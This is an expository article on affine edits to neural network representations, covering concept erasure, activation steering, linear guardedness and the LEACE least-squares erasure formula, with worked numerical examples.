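# Erasing, Steering and Swapping Concepts with Affine Edits to Neural Network Representations

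## Representations, concepts and two kinds of edit

Concept erasure and activation steering both change the vectors that a neural network computes between its input and output. Erasure is meant to remove information from those vectors, so that a classifier can no longer use them to tell, for example, whether a biography describes a man or a woman. Steering pushes the vectors towards a chosen value of a concept, so that a language model writes more politely or keeps mentioning weddings. Researchers use erasure to make classifiers fairer and to find out which information a network relies on. They use steering to control a trained model without retraining it. Many methods of both kinds multiply a vector by a fixed matrix and add a fixed vector, so they can be compared exactly.

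### Representations and class statistics

A language model processes text in layers. At each layer it holds a vector of numbers for every token (a word or a piece of a word). This vector is the *representation* of the input at that layer, written $X$. It has 768 numbers in the smallest version of GPT-2 and 1,600 in the largest. To represent a whole sentence with one vector, researchers often use the last token's vector, because a left-to-right model computes it from all the text before it.

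A *concept label* $Z$ assigns each input a value of some concept, such as toxic or non-toxic. Human annotators usually supply the labels. A label with two values splits a dataset into class 0 and class 1. The *class mean* $\mu_c$ is the average of the representations in class $c$. The *class covariance* $\Sigma_c$ is a matrix whose diagonal entries are the variances of each coordinate within the class and whose off-diagonal entries measure how pairs of coordinates vary together. The *difference in means*, $\delta = \mu_1 - \mu_0$, is the vector from the mean of class 0 to the mean of class 1.

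An *affine map* sends each vector $x$ to $Ax + b$, for a fixed matrix $A$ and vector $b$. Affine maps are convenient for working with class statistics because we can calculate their effect on means and covariances without knowing anything else about the data. If a class has mean $\mu_c$ and covariance $\Sigma_c$, its mean after the map is $A\mu_c + b$ and its covariance is $A\Sigma_c A^\top$. The difference in means, $\delta$, becomes $A\delta$. Because $b$ cancels, shifting all the data by one fixed vector cannot bring the class means closer together.

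A *projection* is a linear map $P$ that changes nothing when applied a second time, $P^2 = P$. It flattens the data onto a subspace, such as a line or a plane. An orthogonal projection moves each point at right angles to that subspace; to remove the direction of a unit vector $u$, it computes $x - (x \cdot u)u$. An *oblique projection* moves points at some other angle. In the plane, the map $(x_1, x_2) \mapsto (0, x_2)$ is orthogonal because it slides each point horizontally onto the vertical axis. The map $(x_1, x_2) \mapsto (x_2, x_2)$ is oblique because it slides each point horizontally onto the diagonal. Both maps send points that differ only horizontally to the same point.

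Researchers test whether representations encode a concept by training a *linear probe*, a classifier that computes a weighted sum of the entries of $X$ and predicts class 1 if the sum exceeds a threshold. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, ran 8,960 texts with human toxicity labels through a language model and recorded the vector that each attention head (one of the units working in parallel inside a layer) produced at the last token. They trained a probe for each head on four fifths of the texts and used its accuracy on the remaining fifth to measure how well that head separates toxic from non-toxic text. High accuracy shows that the information is present in a simple form, but not that the model's output depends on it.

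### An example in the plane

Two equally common classes in the plane will serve for calculations throughout. Class 0 has its mean at $(-1, 0)$ and class 1 at $(1, 0)$, so $\delta = (2, 0)$. Both have the same covariance:

$$\Sigma_0 = \Sigma_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Within a class, the first coordinate has variance 2 and the second has variance 1, and points that lie far to the right tend to lie high as well. Pooling the classes adds some horizontal spread, since the means themselves sit apart. For equally common classes the addition is $\delta\delta^\top/4$, which gives the total covariance

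$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The best linear probe uses both coordinates, even though the class means differ only in the first. Along the first coordinate, the means are 2 apart and each class has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}$, so the gap is about 1.4 standard deviations. The second coordinate has the same mean and variance in both classes and is useless as a predictor by itself, but subtracting it cancels part of the noise in the first. The class means of $x_1 - x_2$ are still 2 apart, but the variance within each class falls to $2 + 1 - 2 \cdot 1 = 1$, so the gap becomes two standard deviations. If the classes are normally distributed, a threshold halfway between the means gives about 76% accuracy with the first coordinate alone and about 84% with $x_1 - x_2$.

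*Whitening* is a change of coordinates that takes such correlations out of the pooled data. The pooled cloud has its longest axis along $(0.92, 0.38)$, with variance 3.41, and its shortest axis at right angles to that, with variance 0.59. Whitening divides by the standard deviation along each axis (1.85 along the long one, 0.77 along the short one) and leaves a round cloud with variance 1 in every direction. The matrix that does this is

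$$W = \Sigma^{-1/2} \approx \begin{pmatrix} 0.65 & -0.27 \\ -0.27 & 1.19 \end{pmatrix},$$

and multiplying out confirms that $W \Sigma W$ is the identity matrix, up to rounding. (When the data have no variance at all in some direction, $\Sigma$ has no inverse and a pseudo-inverse takes its place.)

The class means are now at $(-0.65, 0.27)$ and $(0.65, -0.27)$. Their difference is $(1.31, -0.54)$, which points 22.5 degrees below the horizontal. In the new coordinates, the best probe, $x_1 - x_2$, also has weights $(1.31, -0.54)$. So the difference in means and the best probe, which were 45 degrees apart in the original plane, now point the same way. Whitening appears so often in the theory of these edits because, once the pooled data have equal variance in every direction, the direction in which the class means differ is also the direction in which a linear probe separates the classes best.

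### Two aims

*Concept erasure* is an edit after which a stated family of classifiers cannot recover $Z$ from the representation. In most of the theory, these classifiers are linear probes. *LEACE* (2023), which introduced a closed formula for linear erasure, motivates erasure by fairness, since a classifier should not base its decisions on gender or race, and by interpretability, since researchers can remove a concept and observe how the model's behaviour changes. But a nonlinear probe can readily recover an attribute that a linear method has erased, as Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) stress in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*.

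*Steering* moves representations towards a chosen concept value to change what the model does. The usual method takes two sets of texts, one that shows the concept and one that does not, and uses the difference between their mean representations as the steering vector $\delta$. While the model generates, the edit adds a multiple of this vector at a chosen layer, $x \mapsto x + \alpha\delta$. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) describes the difference in means as a widely used estimator of steering directions, and Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues (2026), in *MidSteer*, define the steering vector that way. The strength $\alpha$ needs tuning for each concept and task, because too large a value degrades the model's performance.

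A negative $\alpha$ pushes representations away from the concept. *SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark for steering image representations, lists this as a way of removing a concept, but it is not erasure in the sense defined above. Adding the same vector to every representation leaves $\delta$ unchanged, and a probe with a shifted threshold works as well as before. *Attenuating Bias in Word Vectors* (2019) uses the same operation as a simple baseline for debiasing, subtracting one gender vector from all word vectors. This does not erase gender, for the same reason.

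The two edits also suit different experiments. According to *Causal Interventions on Continuous Variables* (2026), erasing a variable tests whether the model needs it, while moving a representation along the variable's direction tests whether the movement has predictable effects.

Erasure and steering developed separately. Schmidt's blog post *Rejecting the gender binary* (2015) removed the he–she and man–woman directions from word vectors trained on reviews of university teachers, after which "guy" rose from the 1,826th nearest neighbour of "she" to about the sixth. Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, independently extracted a gender direction from ten word pairs and projected it out of the vectors of words that should be neutral. Later erasure methods applied such projections to the representations of language models. An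 early steering paper, *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models* (2022), used gradient descent to find, for each sentence, a vector that makes a frozen model likely to produce it. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, avoided this search by subtracting the activations for the prompt "Hate" from those for "Love" and adding the result to the model's activations. They describe their method as following earlier work on smile directions in image generators and analogies between word vectors.

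### Why erasing toxicity is not detoxifying

An engineer who wants a language model to stop writing abuse might erase the concept of toxicity from its representations. Singh, Ravfogel and colleagues (2024) object in *Representation Surgery* that the model may then lose the ability to distinguish toxic from non-toxic text, which would not in itself make non-toxic text more likely. The model could even produce toxic text more often than before.

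In the running example, one class is civil text and the other is abusive text. An erasure that brings both class means to the origin moves the average abusive text halfway towards the civil class, and the average civil text just as far towards the abusive one. A language model computes next-word probabilities from the representation, so civil and abusive passages may well get more similar continuations after the edit. Whether those continuations are civil depends on how the rest of the network processes vectors near the origin, which the erasure condition does not constrain.

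Singh and colleagues offer this as a possibility. Their main toxicity experiment compares steering maps with other ways of detoxifying a model but includes no erased model, so it doesn't test whether erasure raises toxicity. Li and colleagues provide indirect support for it. They trained a series of one-billion-parameter models on a constant amount of clean web text plus a growing share, from 0 to 25%, of posts from the forum 4chan. Probes separated toxic from non-toxic text more accurately in the model with the most 4chan data than in the model with none ($p = 0.0002$). More 4chan data made the models more toxic without steering but, up to a point, less toxic with it. Steering thus seems to work better when a model's representations clearly separate toxic from non-toxic text, and erasure would remove that separation. However, Li and colleagues varied the training data and did not erase anything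 from a trained model, so they did not test this inference directly.

*Breaking Bad Tokens* (2025) gives a second reason to keep the distinction. It argues that detoxification should mute toxic output without deleting what the model has learned about toxic language, because editing or completely erasing that knowledge can create serious safety risks through malicious attacks. To check that steering preserves the knowledge, the researchers asked a small Gemma model, with and without steering, questions such as why racial slurs are harmful. They read the answers and found them similar, apart from some censored or garbled swear words.

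None of this rules out detoxifying a model by some form of erasure. Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026), in *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization*, lowered toxic output by training models until a classifier could hardly tell the representations of toxic continuations from those of benign ones. A second part of the training objective preserved the models' behaviour on benign text. Their method is fine-tuning rather than an affine edit, but it avoids the problem Singh and colleagues raise. They object to erasure that doesn't specify where the two classes should merge, and here the classes merged at the benign end.

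### One problem behind both edits

Seen this way, erasure and steering look like two versions of one operation on class means. Linear erasure applies a single affine map to all inputs and makes the means coincide at some common point. Steering, as Singh and colleagues define it, applies an affine map only to the source class, moving its mean to the target's mean and leaving the target class unchanged. In the running example, steering class 0 towards class 1 must move the class 0 mean from $(-1, 0)$ to $(1, 0)$. Steering of this kind is *label-dependent* because whoever applies it must know, or guess, each input's class at that time. The recipe $x \mapsto x + \alpha\delta$ needs no labels once $\delta$ is known, but it cannot make the means coincide because it moves both classes by the same vector.

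A map that sends every representation to the origin makes the class means equal, but it also destroys everything else that $X$ encoded. Researchers in both literatures therefore look for a small edit, usually measured by the mean squared distance it moves the data, $\mathbb{E}\,\|f(X) - X\|^2$. In the running example, this distance is $3 + 1 = 4$ for the map to the origin, the sum of the two total variances. Setting only the first coordinate to zero also makes the class means equal, with a mean squared distance of 3.

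The central question is whether erasure, steering and related edits can all be described as the affine maps that change representations least while satisfying some constraint on class statistics. The constraint might require the classes to have equal means, equal means and covariances, or swapped means. If this description holds, each edit has a formula and a stated guarantee. That would be useful because, according to Gaintseva and colleagues, most methods still rely on heuristic manipulation of vectors.

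Two recent claims about how closely erasure and steering are related are compatible, though they seem to conflict. Simai and colleagues write that none of the earlier linear erasure methods supports steering. Gaintseva and colleagues prove that the projection steering practitioners use to suppress a behaviour is a special case of LEACE, for data with mean zero and identity covariance. An erasure formula merges the classes, and no setting of it turns a member of one class into a member of the other. The connection that Gaintseva and colleagues found is in the minimisation problem that the formula solves, where a different constraint yields a different edit.

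## Equal class means as the shared condition

Erasure and steering both require the two class means to be equal after the edit. Work on erasure usually starts from a different requirement, a limit on what linear probes can predict. The main theoretical result of *LEACE* is that this limit holds exactly when the class means are equal. This equivalence is easy to prove, and most of the later theory relies on it, but it can easily be overstated.

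### Linear guardedness

A linear predictor computes a score $\eta(x) = w \cdot x + b$, and a loss function $\mathcal{L}(\eta, z)$ measures how badly the score fits the true label $z$. The loss is *convex* if its graph, as a function of the score, never rises above the straight line between any two of its points. Squared error is convex, and so is cross-entropy, the usual loss for training probes. For a binary label, cross-entropy turns the score into a probability for class 1, $\sigma(\eta) = 1/(1 + e^{-\eta})$, and the loss is minus the logarithm of the predicted probability of the true class.

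A predictor that ignores $X$ gives every input the same score. The *trivially attainable loss* is the lowest expected loss that such a constant predictor can reach:

$$L_\tau = \inf_{b} \; \mathbb{E}[\mathcal{L}(b, Z)].$$

Under cross-entropy, the best constant predictor outputs the share of class 1 in the data. Its loss is $\log 2 \approx 0.693$ when the classes are equally common and about 0.325 when class 1 makes up a tenth of the data.

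The representation $X$ *linearly guards* $Z$ if no linear predictor improves on the trivially attainable loss, whichever nonnegative convex loss we choose:

$$\mathbb{E}[\mathcal{L}(w \cdot X + b,\, Z)] \;\ge\; L_\tau \quad \text{for all } w,\, b \text{ and all convex } \mathcal{L}.$$

*LEACE* words its formal definition differently, saying that $X$ guards $Z$ if no other random vector would leave the best linear predictor with a higher loss. The two definitions agree because the competing vectors include the one that is always zero. Every predictor is constant on that vector, so its best achievable loss is $L_\tau$. No vector can have a higher best achievable loss, since constant predictors are always available.

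Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2022) introduced the idea in *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*, using only cross-entropy loss. They measured how far the best predictor in a given family lowers the loss below $L_\tau$, and called a representation $\varepsilon$-guarded if the reduction is smaller than $\varepsilon$. When cross-entropy is the only loss, the definition in *LEACE* amounts to $\varepsilon$-guardedness for every positive $\varepsilon$.

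### Four equivalent conditions

*LEACE* proves that the following conditions are equivalent, provided that every class has positive probability and $X$ has a finite mean:

1. $X$ linearly guards $Z$.
2. All class means are equal, and so equal to the overall mean $\mathbb{E}[X]$.
3. Every coordinate of $X$ has zero covariance with the label.
4. Every linear predictor has the same average output in every class.

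*LEACE* calls the last condition statistical parity and defines it in its appendix as $\mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid Z = z] = \mathbb{E}[f(X)]$ for every $z$. It follows from condition 2 because the average score in class $c$ is $w \cdot \mu_c + b$. Conversely, these averages can agree for every $w$ only if the class means agree. The condition makes average scores equal across classes, but not necessarily how often scores cross a threshold.

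The proof that equal means imply guardedness uses Jensen's inequality: the average of a convex function is at least the function's value at the average. Applied within each class, it gives

$$\mathbb{E}[\mathcal{L}(w \cdot X + b,\, Z)] \;\ge\; \sum_c P(Z = c)\, \mathcal{L}(w \cdot \mu_c + b,\, c).$$

The right-hand side is the predictor's loss if we replace every point with its class mean. If all class means equal some vector $\mu$, the score $w \cdot \mu + b$ is the same in every term, so the right-hand side is the expected loss of a constant predictor, which is at least $L_\tau$.

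For the converse, we need only one convex loss that exposes any difference in means, and cross-entropy is such a loss. Let $p = P(Z = 1)$. The best constant predictor has $w = 0$ and outputs the probability $p$ for every input. At that point the derivative of the expected loss with respect to the weights is

$$\mathbb{E}[(\sigma(\eta) - Z)\,X] = \mathbb{E}[(p - Z)\,X] = -\,\mathrm{Cov}(X, Z).$$

If the constant predictor is optimal, this derivative must be zero, and so must the covariance. If the covariance isn't zero, moving the weights slightly in its direction lowers the loss. In the running example, the covariance is $(0.5, 0)$, and a weight of 0.1 on the first coordinate reduces the expected loss from 0.693 to about 0.647. The proof in *LEACE* extends the argument to any number of classes.

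With some convex losses, a linear probe may do no better than a constant predictor even when the class means differ. Suppose that class 1 makes up 90% of the data and sits at $-1$ and $+1$ equally often, while class 0 always sits at 0.5. A constant predictor then minimises the hinge loss, which support vector machines use, although the mean is 0 for class 1 and 0.5 for class 0. A probe's failure with one particular loss is therefore weaker evidence than the definition requires.

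Conditions 2 and 3 are the same condition in different units. For a binary label, the definition of covariance gives

$$\mathrm{Cov}(X, Z) = \mathbb{E}[XZ] - \mathbb{E}[X]\,\mathbb{E}[Z] = p\,(\mu_1 - \mathbb{E}[X]).$$

The overall mean is $\mathbb{E}[X] = (1 - p)\mu_0 + p\mu_1$. Substituting it leaves

$$\mathrm{Cov}(X, Z) = p(1 - p)(\mu_1 - \mu_0) = \mathrm{Var}(Z)\,\delta.$$

EleutherAI, a research group whose members co-wrote *LEACE*, proves a version for several classes in a blog post, with one such equation for each class against the rest. In the running example, $\mathrm{Var}(Z) = 1/4$ and $\delta = (2, 0)$, which gives the covariance $(0.5, 0)$ used above. $\mathrm{Var}(Z)$ affects the size of the covariance but never whether it is zero. If class 1 made up 1% of the data, the same $\delta$ would produce a covariance about 25 times smaller, so a small covariance for a rare concept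 does not show that the class means are close.

All these conditions refer to averages over one population. As He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, point out, an eraser equalises the class means of the sample on which we fit it, and not automatically those of new data. They also prove that equality in the whole population conflicts with equality inside subgroups. One of their cases is a set of chest radiographs, where $Z$ records whether the patient has a chest tube and a second label $W$ records a collapsed lung. Suppose that within each diagnosis the mean representation is the same with and without a tube: $m_1$ for patients with a collapsed lung and $m_0$ for the others. The overall means of the two tube classes then differ by

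$$(\pi_1 - \pi_0)(m_1 - m_0),$$

where $\pi_z$ is the share of collapsed lungs in tube class $z$. These shares differ, because tubes and collapsed lungs tend to occur together. The overall means can therefore agree only if $m_1 = m_0$, in which case the representation no longer carries any linear information about the diagnosis. An edit that equalises the overall means must give up that information or leave the tube linearly detectable among patients with the same diagnosis.

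### The same constraint in steering

Singh and colleagues restate the equivalence for two classes and base their theory of steering on it, requiring the class means to be equal. When they are, the steered members of the source class and the unchanged members of the target class together satisfy the guardedness condition. The edits differ in which class they move and what the shared mean is.

An eraser that does not know the labels applies the same affine map to both classes, so the class means coincide only if its matrix $A$ satisfies $A\delta = 0$. The map must therefore send points that differ only along $\delta$ to the same point. This constraint does not determine where the class means meet. The formula in *LEACE*, which makes the smallest edit, keeps the overall mean in place, so both class means move there. In the running example, the overall mean is the origin. If 90% of the data belonged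 to class 0, it would be $(-0.8, 0)$, and the mean of the rare class would move nine times as far as the mean of the common one.

Steering from class 0 to class 1 moves the class 0 mean to the class 1 mean, whatever the class proportions. Because the map acts only on class 0, it doesn't need to collapse any direction, and adding $\delta$ to every class 0 representation is enough.

An eraser that is given the labels can also avoid flattening. EleutherAI derives one that, when the classes are equally common, adds $\delta/2$ to every member of class 0 and subtracts $\delta/2$ from every member of class 1. In the running example, both class means again end up at the origin, but each class keeps its full spread.

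All three edits satisfy the condition equally well, so a guardedness test cannot distinguish them. But the edited representations differ in their overall mean or spread, so the rest of the network may respond differently to each edit.

### Two rings with the same centre

A nonlinear classifier may still be able to predict the label when the class means are equal. For example, if class 0 is spread evenly over a circle of radius 1 and class 1 over a circle of radius 3, both centered at the origin, then both class means are at the origin and the representation linearly guards the label. But a classifier that predicts class 1 whenever $x_1^2 + x_2^2 > 4$ is always correct.

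Guardedness thus depends on both the representation and the family of predictors. If we added the squared coordinates $x_1^2$ and $x_2^2$ to the representation, each would have a mean of 0.5 in one class and 4.5 in the other, and a linear probe would separate the rings. The rings also have different covariances, so an edit that matches covariances as well as means could make the two classes identical by rescaling one circle to the size of the other.

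An edit that removes a concept for linear probes can make it easier for nonlinear models to extract. EleutherAI warns that the label-dependent eraser can do this. In preliminary experiments, deep networks trained from scratch on the edited data often recovered the concept better than networks trained on the original data. For example, suppose both classes take only positive whole-number values, with means 2.0 and 2.6. The eraser adds 0.3 to every point in class 0 and subtracts 0.3 from every point in class 1. The means are now equal, but every value in class 0 ends in .3 and every value in class 1 ends in .7, so a nonlinear model could identify the class of every input from the decimal digit.

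A neural network can exploit such structure with a simple nonlinear classifier. Ravfogel and colleagues consider four clusters, one in each quadrant of the plane, with each class occupying two diagonally opposite quadrants. If the clusters are equal in size, with one class at $(1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$ and the other at $(1,-1)$ and $(-1,1)$, the two classes have equal means. A classifier with four output labels can still identify the quadrant, even though the boundary between any two labels is a straight line. A second classifier, given only the chosen label, can then recover the class. The guarantee no longer applies because choosing the highest-scoring label is a nonlinear step.

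Ravfogel and colleagues tested this on short biographies represented by the language model BERT. They first edited the representations with an earlier erasure method until log-linear probes (linear probes that output probabilities) predicted gender at most 2% better than always guessing the majority. They then trained a pair of classifiers solely so that the second could recover gender from the first one's predicted label. With four to eight labels, the pair recovered nearly all the gender information. Much less leaked with two labels, and the least leaked when the first classifier predicted professions in the ordinary way. The experiment showed that classifiers built to leak gender can do so, but not that ordinary multiclass classifiers leak as much.

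### A linear classifier that is right 95% of the time

The guarantee also does not rule out an accurate linear classifier. Suppose two equally common classes lie on a line. Class 0 is always at 0, and class 1 is at $-1$ with probability 0.9 and at 9 with probability 0.1. The mean of class 1 is $0.9 \cdot (-1) + 0.1 \cdot 9 = 0$, so the class means are equal and the representation linearly guards the label. But a classifier that assigns points below $-0.5$ to class 1 and all others to class 0 is correct on all of class 0 and 90% of class 1, for an overall accuracy of 95%.

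The linear score behind this threshold is $\eta(x) = -x - 0.5$, which is positive for points to the left of $-0.5$. Its cross-entropy is easy to calculate:

| Points | Share of data | Score | Decision | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class 0 at 0 | 50% | −0.5 | correct | 0.474 |
| Class 1 at −1 | 45% | 0.5 | correct | 0.474 |
| Class 1 at 9 | 5% | −9.5 | wrong | 9.500 |

The expected loss is about 0.925, above the 0.693 of a predictor that ignores the input. Accuracy counts every error equally, while a convex loss also depends on how far a point lies on the wrong side. Here 95% of the data lie on the correct side by 0.5 and 5% lie on the wrong side by 9.5, so the signed distances average to zero, since $0.95 \cdot 0.5 = 0.05 \cdot 9.5$. Multiplying the score by a small factor brings the loss closer to 0.693 but never below it.

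Rarer and more distant outliers make the gap larger. If class 1 is at $-1$ with probability 0.99 and at 99 with probability 0.01, the means are still equal and the same threshold has 99.5% accuracy. Only perfect accuracy is impossible, because a threshold that separated the classes completely would also separate their means. Under $\varepsilon$-guardedness, even perfect accuracy is possible. Ravfogel and colleagues note that a classifier that always gives the correct label a probability slightly above one half is never wrong, yet its cross-entropy can be arbitrarily close to $\log 2$.

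The gap was known in learning theory before anyone applied it to erasure. *Minimizing The Misclassification Error Rate Using a Surrogate Convex Loss* (Ben-David, Loker and colleagues, 2012) places most of each class close to zero on the correct side, at $M$ or $-M$, and a small fraction $\nu$ at distance 1 on the wrong side. A threshold at zero has error rate $\nu$. When $M$ is small enough, minimising the usual convex losses gives a classifier that points the wrong way and misclassifies almost everything. The class means coincide at $M = \nu/(1 - \nu)$, where the outliers offset the rest. With $\nu = 0.05$, this is $M \approx 0.053$, and the threshold at zero is still right 95% of the time.

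A linear classifier can therefore beat chance even when a concept is guarded, although Singh and colleagues and EleutherAI both describe guardedness as ruling this out. The rings are also a counterexample. A vertical line at $x_1 = 1$ has all of the inner ring on its left and 39% of the outer ring on its right, which makes it about 70% accurate. The description is correct when the classes are normally distributed with the same covariance, as in the running example. An affine map that equalises the means of such classes makes their distributions identical, so no classifier of any kind can beat chance.

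The distinction matters less in practice than these examples suggest, because most linear probes are fitted by minimising a convex loss rather than the number of errors. Minimising the number of errors is NP-hard in general, as Ben-David and colleagues note. Logistic regression fitted to guarded data yields the constant predictor. This is consistent with *LEACE*, where logistic regression predicted gender from edited BERT representations no better than chance. But that result does not rule out a more accurate linear classifier fitted another way.

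Ranking measures have the same limitation. A common measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen member of class 1 scores higher than a randomly chosen member of class 0, with ties counting as half. He and colleagues note that a linear probe minimizing a strictly convex loss has an AUROC of exactly 0.5 on guarded data, because its score is constant. Other linear scores can do better. In the example on the line, the score $-x$ ranks class 1 above class 0 with probability 0.9.

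Demographic parity, a fairness criterion, usually requires a classifier to make each decision equally often in every group. That constraint is awkward to optimise, so some methods replace the decision with the linear score, which *Addressing Fairness in Classification with a Model-Agnostic Multi-Objective Algorithm* (2020) calls a linear relaxation. With no tolerance, the relaxed constraint requires equal average scores across groups, which *LEACE* calls statistical parity. In *Too Relaxed to Be Fair*, Lohaus, Perrot and Von Luxburg (2020) show that models can satisfy many such relaxed constraints and still be "surprisingly unfair". In the example on the line, every linear score has the same average in both groups, yet the threshold at $-0.5$ assigns class 1 to 90% of one group and none of the other.

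Ravfogel and colleagues obtain a guarantee about decisions from a stronger premise. If the classes are equally common and no linear classifier exceeds chance accuracy by $\varepsilon$ or more, then for any two-way linear classifier, the differences in decision rates between the classes add up to at most $4\varepsilon$ over the two decisions. In the example on the line, the best linear classifier exceeds chance by 0.45 and the two differences of 0.9 add up to 1.8, so this bound cannot be improved.

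## Erasing a concept with the smallest affine change

Many affine maps satisfy the condition $A\delta = 0$. In the running example, this condition only requires the first column of $A$ to be zero, so every map of the form $(x_1, x_2) \mapsto (a x_2, d x_2)$ erases the concept. *LEACE* derives a formula for the map that moves the data least. This map is also called LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure. Computing it requires only the mean and covariance of the representations and their covariance with the label.

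### Deriving the formula

We look for a matrix $A$ and a vector $b$ that change the data as little as possible and leave no covariance with the label:

$$\min_{A,\,b}\; \mathbb{E}\,\|AX + b - X\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathrm{Cov}(AX + b,\, Z) = 0.$$

Let $\mu$ be the overall mean of $X$ and $\Sigma$ its total covariance. We start with a binary label, for which the constraint is $A\delta = 0$.

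Centring the data settles $b$. With $\tilde X = X - \mu$, the change to a representation is

$$AX + b - X = (A - I)\tilde X + c, \qquad c = A\mu + b - \mu.$$

Since $\tilde X$ has mean zero, the cross term in the mean squared change is zero, leaving $\mathbb{E}\,\|(A - I)\tilde X\|^2 + \|c\|^2$. The constraint does not involve $b$, so we can set $b = \mu - A\mu$, which makes $c$ zero. The best map therefore leaves the overall mean unchanged.

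Whitening simplifies the remaining problem. The vector $Y = W\tilde X$, with $W = \Sigma^{-1/2}$, has identity covariance, so $\mathbb{E}\,\|MY\|^2$ is the sum of the squared entries of $M$ for any matrix $M$. If we substitute $\tilde X = \Sigma^{1/2} Y$ and write $B = A\Sigma^{1/2}$, the objective becomes the sum of the squared differences between corresponding entries of $B$ and $\Sigma^{1/2}$. The constraint becomes $Bv = 0$, where $v = W\delta$ is the whitened difference in means.

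The problem is now one of plain geometry. $Bv = 0$ means that every row of $B$ is perpendicular to $v$. We can choose each row separately, and the closest permitted row is the corresponding row of $\Sigma^{1/2}$ minus its component along $v$:

$$B = \Sigma^{1/2}\left(I - \frac{vv^\top}{\|v\|^2}\right).$$

In whitened coordinates, then, the best edit is an orthogonal projection. Returning to the original coordinates with $A = BW$ gives the LEACE map:

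$$r(x) = x - \Sigma^{1/2}\,\frac{vv^\top}{\|v\|^2}\,W\,(x - \mu).$$

Reading from right to left, we centre $x$, whiten it, keep only its component along $v$, unwhiten that component and subtract it from $x$. The same map is best for every norm that comes from an inner product. It leaves $x$ unchanged along any direction in which the data do not vary.

When a label has more than two values, its covariance with $X$ is a matrix $\Sigma_{XZ}$ with several columns. The argument is the same, except that we project out the whole subspace spanned by the columns of $W\Sigma_{XZ}$. With $k$ classes this subspace has at most $k - 1$ dimensions, so for two classes LEACE removes at most one direction, as He and colleagues also note. *LEACE* reports that erasing 18 part-of-speech tags from BERT lowered the rank of the representations by 17. An earlier method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), repeatedly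 trains a probe and projects out the directions the probe uses. After 20 rounds, INLP had lowered the rank by 360, and a classifier could still predict the tags better than by always guessing the most common one.

### Measuring along one direction and moving along another

For two classes the formula becomes much shorter, because $\Sigma^{1/2}v = \delta$ and $Wv = \Sigma^{-1}\delta$:

$$r(x) = x - \frac{w \cdot (x - \mu)}{w \cdot \delta}\,\delta, \qquad w = \Sigma^{-1}\delta.$$

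The map subtracts a multiple of $\delta$ from each point, and $w$ determines the size of that multiple. Up to scale, $w$ is the weight vector of the linear probe that predicts the label with the smallest squared error. So LEACE moves each point parallel to $\delta$ until its score on that probe equals the average score.

In the running example,

$$\Sigma^{-1} = \frac{1}{2}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ -1 & 3 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad w = \Sigma^{-1}\delta = (1, -1), \qquad w \cdot \delta = 2.$$

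The probe score is $x_1 - x_2$, which is the best probe found earlier. The map subtracts $\frac{1}{2}(x_1 - x_2)\,(2, 0)$, so that

$$r(x_1, x_2) = (x_2,\, x_2).$$

Every point moves horizontally onto the diagonal. The point $(3, 1)$ has a score of 2 and moves two units left to $(1, 1)$. The longer calculation in whitened coordinates gives the same result. Whitening sends $(3, 1)$ to about $(1.69, 0.38)$, whose component along $v$ is $(1.31, -0.54)$. Subtracting that component leaves $(0.38, 0.92)$, and unwhitening turns this into $(1, 1)$.

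Whitening with the covariance inside the classes instead of the pooled covariance gives the same map. *Measurement-Gated Provenance Attenuation for Frozen EEG Representations* (2026) uses this within-class whitening to remove information about the source of brain recordings. It assumes two normally distributed classes with equal covariance and shows that, of the matrices that send the whitened mean difference $v$ to zero, the closest to the identity is $I - vv^\top/\|v\|^2$. The maps agree because pooling the classes only adds spread along $\delta$. If $\Sigma_w$ is the average within-class covariance and $p$ the share of class 1, then $\Sigma = \Sigma_w + p(1-p)\delta\delta^\top$. Multiplying this by $\Sigma_w^{-1}\delta$ gives a multiple of $\delta$, so $\Sigma_w^{-1}\delta$ and $\Sigma^{-1}\delta$ point the same way. In the running example, $\Sigma_w^{-1}\delta = (2, -2)$ and $\Sigma^{-1}\delta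 = (1, -1)$.

### Oblique and orthogonal projections

In the running example, LEACE is an oblique projection. Erasure methods before 2023 used orthogonal projections, which here means $(x_1, x_2) \mapsto (0, x_2)$. *LEACE* traces this habit to the well-known fact that orthogonal projection takes a point to the nearest point of a given subspace. In erasure, though, the subspace isn't given, because the condition $A\delta = 0$ fixes only the direction that the map collapses and lets us choose where the points end up.

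The costs in the running example show what the choice is worth. For a map of the form $(a x_2, d x_2)$, the mean squared change is

$$\mathbb{E}(a x_2 - x_1)^2 + \mathbb{E}(d x_2 - x_2)^2 = (a^2 - 2a + 3) + (d - 1)^2.$$

This is smallest at $a = d = 1$, the LEACE map, where it equals 2. For the orthogonal projection, $a = 0$ and $d = 1$, and it equals 3. Both maps make the class means equal, but LEACE keeps 2 of the original total variance of 4, while the orthogonal projection keeps 1.

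LEACE changes the points less than the orthogonal projection does because the two coordinates are correlated. Points with a larger $x_2$ tend to have a larger $x_1$, so we can still partly predict $x_1$ from $x_2$ after removing $x_1$. The best linear prediction of $x_1$ from $x_2$ is $x_2$, so LEACE replaces $x_1$ with $x_2$, while the orthogonal projection replaces it with zero. In general, LEACE replaces each coordinate with its best linear prediction from the linear combinations of coordinates that are uncorrelated with the label.

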